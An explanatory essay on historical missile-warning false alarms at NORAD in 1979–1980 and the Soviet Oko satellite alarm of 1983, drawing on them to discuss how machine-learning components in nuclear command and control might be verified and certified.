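# What False Alarms in Missile Warning Systems Imply for Certifying AI

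## How missile warning works and what it means to certify software

A missile warning system uses sensors, computers, communication links and command posts to detect missile launches and report them to the people who would decide on a response. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), through which a country's leaders control its nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems across ground, air and space.

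Missile warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. The best-known false alarms came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, in 1979 and 1980, and from a Soviet satellite network in 1983. The US military now plans to bring machine learning into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and one hope is that it will reduce false alarms. Before the military does so, someone will have to decide how much evidence is enough to certify the software.

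### From launch to decision

Two US senators investigated the false alarms of June 1980 and described the American warning system of that time in an unclassified report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). In their account, the first sign of an attack would come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch and compare it with heat signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. The next would come from ground radars, which track the missile's body, not its heat, so the second report rests on different physics. Engineers call this arrangement dual phenomenology.

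The radars would detect different missiles at different times. PAVE PAWS, a pair of radars in Massachusetts and California, would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, would detect intercontinental missiles from Soviet territory several minutes later. Another radar in North Dakota would detect those missiles only towards the end of their flight.

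An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. Senators Hart and Goldwater said that submarine missiles take less time but gave no figure. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for missiles from submarines. The shorter time matters because submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts needed to assess the rest of the attack. The senators therefore assumed that the whole system might be available only briefly.

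In 1980 the reports went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed these data and sent its results to the other three, so their duty officers could compare two separate computations. The remaining sensors, including the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles, sent their data only to NORAD, so the other three posts relied on a single computer centre for warnings from those sensors.

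The hardware has changed since, but events still happen in the same order. Hays expects the first indication of a ballistic missile attack to come from the current infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), followed by indications from upgraded versions of the old radars.

### The three conferences

Ambiguous data led the four command posts to confer by a fixed procedure. As it stood in 1980, the procedure had three levels.

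| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | Judge whether the data show a threat to North America | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat; start steps that help forces survive | 4 |
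| Missile Attack Conference | All senior personnel, including the president | Final step if the threat persists | None |

NORAD's commander ended a Missile Display Conference by judging whether there was a threat. Most of these conferences concerned harmless events, or changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Of the four that went to the second level, only one involved an actual missile launch, which was part of a Soviet training exercise. Two others, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in the warning system's computers.

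Some responses start early in this sequence. Bomber crews have only a few minutes to escape an incoming missile, so the Strategic Air Command could, on its own authority, order them to board their aircraft and start the engines. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, but it means a false alarm can set nuclear forces moving long before a president hears of it.

The modern process, as Hays describes it, also moves from early assessment to a missile attack conference, and ends with another conference that oversees the transmission of orders. The president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses among prepared options. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on warning alone, after the first detonations or only once the attack was over, so outsiders cannot know how much the decision would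 depend on the warning.

### Always and never

American nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never rule, or positive and negative control.

The warning system must meet a similar pair of demands. If it fails to report a real attack, or reports it too late, the attack could destroy the forces and links on which "always" depends. A false alarm could lead to an order that no president would have given knowing the facts. Hart and Goldwater described the same tension in the sensors, which must be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the operators with irrelevant detections. They called the balance "a continuing problem".

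A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it continues. Suppose a satellite measures the brightness *I* of each bright spot and the distance *m*, in pixels, that the spot moves over three successive images. A programmer might write a rule that reports a launch if *I* is above 50 and *m* is above 2.

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. To build one for the same job, engineers would collect past events, label each as a launch or something else, and let an optimisation procedure find the weights that best reproduce the labels. Say it arrives at

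*z* = 0.08*I* + 1.5*m* − 7, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability of a launch. It reports a launch when *p* is above 0.5.

| Event | *I* | *m* | Written rule | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile behind thin cloud | 45 | 3 | No report | *p* = 0.75, reports launch |
| Sunlight glinting off cloud | 90 | 0 | No report | *p* = 0.55, reports launch |
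| Fainter missile | 30 | 3.2 | No report | *p* = 0.55, reports launch |

The rule misses both missiles. The trained detector catches both but also raises a false alarm on the glint. Raising its threshold to 0.6 would remove the false alarm, but the detector would then miss the fainter missile too. No threshold can separate the glint from that missile because they have the same score. Telling them apart requires new information from a third measurement or another sensor.

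### What it means to certify software

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which everyday speech calls mistakes. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure is the wrong output that reaches a user. Suppose the programmer had typed 5 instead of 50. The fault could go unnoticed for years, until a warm patch of ground with a brightness of 20 seemed to drift across the image. The program would then mark the patch as a launch, which is the error. The failure would occur when the mark reached a command post as a warning. A check, such as a comparison with a second computer, can stop an error from becoming a failure. In June 1980 the fault was a bad chip, which wrote false missile counts into messages that NORAD sent out.

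An engineer who finds the 5 can correct it and leave everything else alone. The trained detector's false alarm is harder to trace because the training procedure worked as intended. The training data may have held too few motionless glints, or two measurements may never have been enough. Retraining may fix the false alarm, but it also changes the weights, which changes the scores of events that the detector used to get right.

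Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification fits the real task. A reviewer can easily verify the written rule by reading one line and trying values on either side of 50 and 2. But the rule fails validation, because a program can meet this specification perfectly and still miss a missile behind thin cloud.

The trained detector has no comparable specification. Nobody has written down which combinations of brightness and movement should count as a launch; there are only labelled examples. Engineers can set a statistical requirement, such as catching 99 per cent of the launches in a test set, and verify that the detector meets it. Whether it will do as well in service depends on how closely the test set resembles future launches and glints, which is a question of validation.

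Certification is a formal decision by a responsible authority that the evidence suffices for a stated use. Hays describes certification in NC3 as a process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended and brings no ambiguity, error or vulnerability into the chain of command, even under attack. SBIRS has been certified this way. The directives that govern the process are classified, so outsiders cannot see which tests a system must pass. In practice, certification must tolerate some ambiguity, because certified sensors produce ambiguous detections that people have always had to sort out. Read literally, though, Hays's description leaves little room for a component that outputs a probability of 0.55.

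Certification is already falling behind, even without machine learning. According to Hays, the United States is deploying constellations of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, faster than it can settle how to certify them. Some may contribute to warning without certification. He suggests that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and he asks how to weigh lower-quality data alongside them. A learned component that combined both kinds of data would weigh them in a way set by its training, whether or not anyone had approved that weighting.

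### Where AI stands in late 2026

Missile warning has long used automation. By the 1970s, American warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of infrared signatures, and computers had filtered radar returns even earlier. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), an overview published in November by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat. The public evidence on newer methods consists of plans, tenders and development projects, which do not establish that any machine-learning component is in operational use in nuclear warning.

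The clearest official plan is the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. In it General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that this adoption was not yet complete. He promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision. The word "informing" brings missile warning within that promise, because warning systems exist to inform the president.

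Congress had already declared as policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not weaken the safeguards on nuclear weapons. The passage that Hays quotes lists three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a launch. It does not list missile warning, though a false warning could lead to a launch order that was properly validated and carried out by people using weapons that worked as intended. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

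Saltini and colleagues go further and judge it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They infer this from Cotton's statements, other official hints, and agreements that provided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to US nuclear weapons laboratories or their overseers for research and evaluation. The inference may be right, but the agreements are weak evidence for it in the case of missile warning, because testing a language model at a weapons laboratory is very different from connecting one to a radar.

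"AI in missile warning" can mean at least four jobs. The best documented is signal classification, which is what the toy detector above does. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Neither example shows that the software was put into use for nuclear warning.

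Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture. The newest evidence on it is a call for proposals, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The deadline is 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that merges satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, within five seconds of the data's arrival and ideally within two. The call concerns space and missile threats and does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) covers it as a missile defence story. Agahi places it in the context of NC3, which is a plausible inference because many of the same sensors serve both purposes.

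The call also requires bidders to document their models, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them. It lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance against representative operational test cases only as a "differentiator", a feature that would set one bid above another. Buying a prototype without requiring that ability is reasonable, but the same approach would be a weak basis for certification.

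There is much less evidence of plans for text summaries, in which a language model condenses reports for a commander. Hays lists language processing among the tools that may one day speed up communication between people and machines in NC3. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to read intelligence reports, but its call asks for visual displays and alerts, not written summaries.

An AI that made recommendations would go beyond describing an attack to proposing what to do about it. Hays discusses, as possibilities, tools that might model an adversary's reactions or point out options that officials had overlooked, and reports that most analysts want AI confined to supporting human judgement. An older objection comes from Senators Hart and Goldwater, who concluded in 1980 that the job of determining whether the country is under attack should stay separate from the job of responding.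 Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, and expect AI to improve several parts of it at once. If they are right, AI will make it harder to keep those two jobs separate.

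## NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on the displays of NORAD and several other command posts. On three days in May and June 1980, a NORAD computer sent other command posts false counts of incoming missiles. Both problems arose in 427M, a system that NORAD relied on for warning before it was finished.

### An unfinished system in live use

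NORAD planned the 427M computer system in the late 1960s for its command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which worked for Congress, audited the system after the false alarms. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), describes 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, in three segments. The communications segment took in sensor data and formatted and routed NORAD's outgoing messages. The NORAD Computer System turned the data into warnings and displayed them. The Space Computational Center tracked satellites. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical because it controlled all traffic in and out.

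The programme should have reached its first full operating stage in 1976, but in May 1981 GAO expected it to do so that November. GAO blamed the delay partly on divided management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It also blamed a 1970 order to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. Programmers had to write more complicated software to compensate, and NORAD put off 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity.

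According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD brought the system online in 1979 anyway. Development continued, and engineers tested new software on the computers that monitored for an attack. NORAD officials knew this was risky. They had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one because of a lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

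### 9 November 1979

The Pentagon gave its first public explanation on the day of the alarm, and Britain's Ministry of Defence (1979) quoted it in a letter to the prime minister's office. At 10.50 a.m. Eastern time, NORAD staff running a computer test loaded a tape that simulated a missile attack on North America. A "possible mechanical malfunction" then sent the simulated attack to other commands. British alarm indicators came on at 16.08 (11.08 in Washington). If both times are right, the data reached Britain 18 minutes after the tape was loaded. However, the letter misdates the alarm to October, so its other details may also be unreliable.

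Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, wrote a longer account for President Jimmy Carter. William Odom, a White House military aide, passed it on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The operations staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. They started the alerting procedures for a mass raid, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. A later briefing by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

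Ten fighter-interceptors took off from bases in Oregon, Michigan and British Columbia. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the defence secretary. Britain ordered Phantom crews to cockpit readiness but resolved the alarm before they climbed into their aircraft. Brown assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

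In less than a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed that the displayed attack did not match the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches that matched the display. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. At Fylingdales, the British site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radar screens were clear, and the staff knew that NORAD had just been running an exercise.

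Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. According to the British letter, NORAD called it false within a minute, while Brown told Carter that officials reached a conclusive judgement in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to formally assess that no attack was under way. These figures may all be right, since an officer can doubt a display long before a commander formally rejects it.

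### The training tape and the unexplained failure

Newspapers at the time reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The Pentagon's statement describes a test that staff had started on purpose, but whose data went to the wrong place. The Department of State (1979) similarly told NATO allies that part of a recorded test scenario had been "erroneously transmitted" outside NORAD's headquarters. GAO wrote that test scenario data had inadvertently entered the online warning computers. Smith, in a later Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, instead writes that testers ran the scenario on the operational system when they should have used an offline backup.

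What could have prevented the alarm depends on which account is true. If an employee picked up the wrong tape, better labels and training might have been enough. If the right tape was running in an authorised test, the fault lay in a system that let simulated missiles appear on the live display.

The best evidence on the cause is a March 1980 letter from NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, to the Air Force chief of staff, because he wrote it after the investigation. Hartinger (1980) described the four-month investigation by a review board that operated much like an aircraft accident board. The board, which held its last test on 14 February, traced the problem to a device called the Message Generator Recorder but could not reproduce its "precise mode of failure". Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Accounts that confidently blame a careless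 technician or a mechanical malfunction therefore go beyond what NORAD's own investigators could establish.

In engineering terms, the failure on 9 November was the false warning on screens in the United States, Canada and Britain. The error behind it was the presence of simulated missiles in the live warning data. One fault was that nothing in the system reliably separated test data from real data. The trigger for the error that morning remains unknown.

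Brown had already told Carter in November that a new rule had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system again without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. When Brown wrote this, about three months before the board's last test, nobody had established the cause.

### Test data passes as real again

Two false alarms occurred in two days in March 1980, according to memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, engineers were testing the new PAVE PAWS radar in California, which was not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly, but in the next, the radar's computer treated a simulated missile as real and reported it to NORAD.

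On 6 March NORAD was running a test of 427M that involved a warning satellite. A ground station in Australia had a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as if it were real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had caused the station to receive the wrong instruction.

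Each time, NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference and went no further. For the second test, it had notified users 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in its command post and opened a voice link, so everyone recognised the mistake at once. Brown's rule prevented people from believing the test data, but the data still got through, once because of software and once because of how a switch was handled. Perry proposed a correction for each cause and immediately sent an assistant secretary to NORAD to look for others.

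### 28 May and 3 June 1980

The next false alarms involved no test data. Brown described them to Carter in a memorandum of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same time the display at the alternate command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody put any forces on alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

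The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater put its start at about 2.26 a.m. Eastern time. The table combines their account with Brown's memorandum and the chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* by Captain Victor Budura (1980), a NORAD officer. Clock times differ between these accounts, so the table shows minutes since the first false threat on SAC's display.

| Minute | Event on 3 June 1980 |
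|---|---|
| −4 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that pose no threat, then clears within seconds |
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 4 | SAC's display has cleared; it orders the engines off but keeps the crews aboard |
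| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| Between 14 and 24 | A display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly already hit |
| 24 | The duty officer moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference |
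| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The national airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, also taxied into position, but this time it stayed on the ground.

Officers soon doubted the numbers. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the counts did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and officers at different posts were seeing different things. The second and third clues had been much weaker in November, because the simulated attack was a coherent scenario designed to look real. Officers in November had to rely mainly on the fact that the sensors had detected nothing.

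The accounts disagree about why the duty officer called the second conference. Hart and Goldwater were told that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, he called it after the display of 220 missiles and asked NORAD for an assessment. In Budura's chronology, NORAD had said the information was false nine minutes earlier, so the alert continued because of the procedures, not the computer.

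The reported length of the alarm varies even more. Reginald Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that the alarms of 3 and 6 June lasted about three minutes each. He may have been counting the time it took to recognise that they were false. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes. SAC's crews nevertheless stayed on alert for about half an hour.

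A well-known story about the November 1979 alarm probably describes the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with a call about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) put that day's alarm at 3 a.m. But the Pentagon put the November test at 10.50 in the morning. The hour and the numbers fit 3 June better, and a note by Odom that the National Security Archive later published shows that he listened in on the conference call that night.

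### 6 June 1980

After 3 June, NORAD analysed its recorded data and installed software, which Budura calls a trap, to catch any repeat of the error. It also restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not stop it.

SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and the display in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference. According to Budura's timeline, NORAD reported no confidence in the warning about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended at minute 4. False numbers kept appearing until minute 14. SAC ended its alert at minute 17.

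GAO lists 6 June among the dates of Threat Assessment Conferences, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Hart and Goldwater do not list it, and Brown and Budura mention only a Missile Display Conference. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, officials kept the alarm below that level. GAO makes another error on the following page, blaming an Oregon radar for a March 1980 alert that its own list attributes to a Soviet training launch.

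### How a zero became a 2

NORAD's main computer analysed the sensor data correctly throughout. It passed its results to a minicomputer called a communications multiplexer, which formatted them as messages for the other command posts. Two multiplexers served two parallel channels, and the one on channel B was faulty.

The multiplexer constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that NORAD's lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including fields for the number of missiles launched from submarines and from land. When there was no attack, the fields held zeros. Hart and Goldwater report that a faulty 74175 integrated circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The fields it changed and the posts that received the altered messages varied at random. A field reading 000 could become 002 or 200, and the receiving computer would display it as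 a number of missiles.

A 74175 stores four bits, which is enough for one decimal digit. In the usual binary code, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. This would explain counts such as 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. It less easily explains the 6 on the Pentagon's display on 6 June or the 9,000 in Maryland on 28 May, since 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001, and each would require two wrong bits.

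There are other reasons for some doubt that the chip was at fault. Investigators found tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses ruled that out as a cause. According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon task force thought the chip was the most likely cause but was not entirely certain. The system had reproduced the error on 6 June, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Intermittent hardware faults often behave this way, so the chip is still the best available explanation.

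The chip alone could not have caused the alarm. No program compared the outgoing message with the main computer's result, and the NORAD staff responsible for the warning could not see the false numbers they were sending, because their own display received its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer. The separate route was also useful, since it gave NORAD a correct picture to compare with SAC's. When SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles on its screen, NORAD could truthfully reply that it had no sign of any.

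The sequence on 3 June therefore started with at least two faults, one in the chip and one in the design of the messages and their checks. The errors were the 2s in the outgoing message, and they became a failure when SAC's display showed them as an attack. A check at the multiplexer's output could have stopped them before that, whether they came from this chip, another chip or a software bug. In its explanation, the Pentagon named both the 46-cent chip and "faulty message design".

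### The repairs

NORAD first stopped using the suspect equipment and switched to its Mission Essential Backup Unit, a standby computer with completely different hardware and software, so a fault in the main system was unlikely to be in the backup too. The backup lacked some displays that NORAD used for detailed attack assessment. The command posts also kept voice circuits open continuously. Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter that a secure telephone line would let officers override false computer indications even faster.

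The main remedy for the November 1979 problem was a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million. It worked like the 427M system inside the mountain but was electrically and physically separate from it, so engineers could test software, and deliberately overload it, without touching the live computers. Once the need was urgent, officials gave the approvals in under two months. Hart and Goldwater put the normal time at 12 to 18 months. The facility began limited operation in September 1980.

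A separate copy of 427M for testing was a better remedy than another rule about tests, because it did not require investigators to know exactly how the test data had escaped. However, it cannot replace every test of the connections between real sites. The tests of March 1980, for example, involved a radar and a satellite station as well as NORAD's computers.

The June alarms led to several changes in the messages:

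- NORAD replaced the line-check message with one that reports only the state of the communications link and has no fields for missile counts.
- New programs follow each message through its preparation and check that the output matches the input.
- A display at NORAD shows what the other posts are receiving, and an alarm sounds if a message with missile counts goes out.
- NORAD's commander must release all outgoing warning messages.

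SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now first had to compare NORAD's warning with data arriving directly from the sensors.

Engineers also added parity checks and a cyclic redundancy check, which detect changes to a message in transit. In a small example of a cyclic redundancy check, the sender and receiver agree on a binary divisor, such as 1011. The sender adds three zeros to the end of the data and divides by 1011, using a form of subtraction that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The sender then replaces the three zeros with the remainder. The receiver divides the whole message by 1011 and accepts it only if the remainder is zero.

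For the digit 0 the data are 0000 and the remainder is 000, so the sender transmits 0000 000. Suppose a fault then turns the digit into a 2. The receiver gets 0010 000 and divides:

10000 − 10110 = 00110

The remainder is 110, so the receiver rejects the message. A parity check adds a single bit that makes the number of 1s even. It would catch this change too, but it would miss a false 6, because 0110 contains an even number of 1s. The cyclic check would catch the false 6, leaving a remainder of 001. Practical cyclic checks use much longer divisors and can detect far more kinds of change.

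The sender has to calculate the remainder before the data reach any component that might corrupt them. If the multiplexer calculated it after the chip had altered the digit, it would transmit 0010 110. That number divides exactly by 1011, so the receiver would accept the false 2. Even a correctly placed check would not have helped on 9 November, because the simulated attack could have passed every check for corruption.

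### What the certifiers could have seen

GAO concluded that the November and June alarms had been preventable and blamed faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. An ordinary review might not have found these weaknesses beforehand.

The contractor Teledyne Brown Engineering audited the 427M software after the alarms. Its preliminary findings, which Hart and Goldwater published in October 1980, were favourable. Within each segment, the auditors could trace requirements to test plans, procedures and reports, and the records for the NORAD Computer System were especially good. The programmers kept direct patches to the machine code to a minimum and controlled them tightly. The auditors also found that test control and safety procedures "appear excellent".

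These findings came after NORAD had spent months tightening its procedures, so they are poor evidence of how it ran tests in November 1979. The praise for traceability is more instructive. Traceability lets a reviewer confirm that each written requirement has a test, but it cannot reveal a missing requirement, such as one to compare every outgoing warning with the main computer's result. A system without that requirement could be well verified, with complete records and every test passed, but poorly validated, because it could still send a false attack warning to SAC.

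Records can also differ from the equipment they describe. When the Air Force physically inspected more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires, it found errors in both the wiring and the documentation. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year. NORAD could therefore have given a certifying authority only a guess at how often the multiplexer had failed in service.

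The line check is a difficult case for any reviewer because it was there to make the system more reliable. It gave early notice of a broken connection, and because it used the real attack format, it also tested much of the path a real warning would take. But it meant that NORAD was constantly sending what amounted to an attack warning, with only the zeros to show that there was no attack. Reviewers who counted the line check as a safeguard would have needed to ask separately what would happen if it failed. The new message removed the danger by leaving out the missile counts. It still shows that the line is open, but it no longer tests the fields that would have to carry the right numbers in a real attack.

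## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and other misread signals

In June 1980 a NORAD computer sent out counts of missiles that no sensor had detected. Other false alarms begin with a real signal, such as a radar echo from the Moon or infrared light from a sunlit high cloud, that the system mistakes for an attack. This can happen even when every part works as intended, because the designers did not allow for these sources.

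When equipment breaks, it no longer meets its specification, and checking the raw sensor data often exposes the error, as it did at NORAD. Raw data are less help with a misread signal because they contain the signal too. Here the fault is in the specification, which did not cover a condition the system encountered in service. This is a failure of validation, and a similar problem in trained models is called distribution shift. GAO thought the NORAD computer failures were preventable but warned that sensors could again report launches wrongly because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

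### How Oko watched for missiles

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites belonged to a system called Oko, the Russian word for "eye". Each satellite flew a long, narrow orbit and circled the Earth twice a day. Near the top of one of its two daily loops, high over northern Europe, it looked across the Arctic at the American missile fields, which lay close to the visible edge of the Earth. This grazing angle let the satellite detect a missile's exhaust against black space.

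Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the grazing view also kept out sunlight. Light reflected from low clouds or the ground had to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere to reach the satellite. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared light strongly at certain wavelengths, and the three researchers believe that Oko's sensors used one of these, either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. The same air hid a missile until it had climbed to at least 10 kilometres at the shorter wavelength, or at least 30 at the longer. The designers thus gave up detecting missiles in roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

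Each Oko satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites (Podvig, 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The military put Oko on combat duty in 1982, but its problems, including faulty software, continued.

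Forden and his co-authors write that nine satellites were in orbit at the time of the 1983 alarm. Nine was the system's full strength, but by Podvig's count the system did not reach it until 1987. His list of launches and failures indicates that seven were working in September 1983.

### 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at Serpukhov-15, the Oko control centre south-west of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders had feared a surprise American attack for some time.

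Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported two more, and then another two, according to *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Imbrie and Buchanan's book on AI and war. The message on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike", and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence.

Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The operators could also look at images from the satellite's sensors, separately from the computer's assessment. Podvig writes that the images did not confirm a launch, but Chatham House, a British research institute, says that poor weather prevented a visual check. The absence of a missile in the images would have been evidence against an attack only if the view was clear.

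Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds of that at 50/50. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, had no confirmation from radar, and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable.

### The sunlight explanation

According to most current accounts, Oko misidentified sunlight on clouds as burning rocket motors. Forden, Podvig and Postol published this reconstruction in 2000 and called it a guess.

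In their account, the satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, which was just reaching the top of its orbit. They write that at the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have met the sun if extended into space. They suppose that scattered high clouds lay over Malmstrom, above most of the air that normally absorbed reflected sunlight. The designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds, which usually scatter light in every direction, acted as mirrors and sent a far brighter reflection towards the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

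Several facts support the reconstruction. The alarm came three days after the autumn equinox, and Podvig's satellite list shows that Cosmos 1382 was working at the time. The best evidence is a high-level Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. That finding is public only through the memoirs of a retired general, Yuri Votintsev. It supports sunlight as the cause but does not confirm that clouds over Montana were involved.

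Other parts of the explanation are weaker. The article cites no weather record for the clouds. Midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, where the sun would have been about 40 degrees above the horizon. That is too high for the sun to lie on a straight line with Malmstrom and a satellite low in Montana's sky. Clouds could still have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, but the alignment must have been looser than the article describes.

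Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the warning. A mirror-like reflection that reached one satellite would probably have missed another at a different point in its orbit. If the report is right, the error more likely arose in the processing on the ground, which handled the data from all the satellites.

The American system of the period had a check against such reflections. Its satellites scanned the Earth every ten seconds, and the system compared the brightness of each spot, about a kilometre across, with its brightness in the scans before and after. A missile would usually have moved to a different spot between scans, while a reflection would have moved little. It is not publicly known whether Oko's software made a similar comparison.

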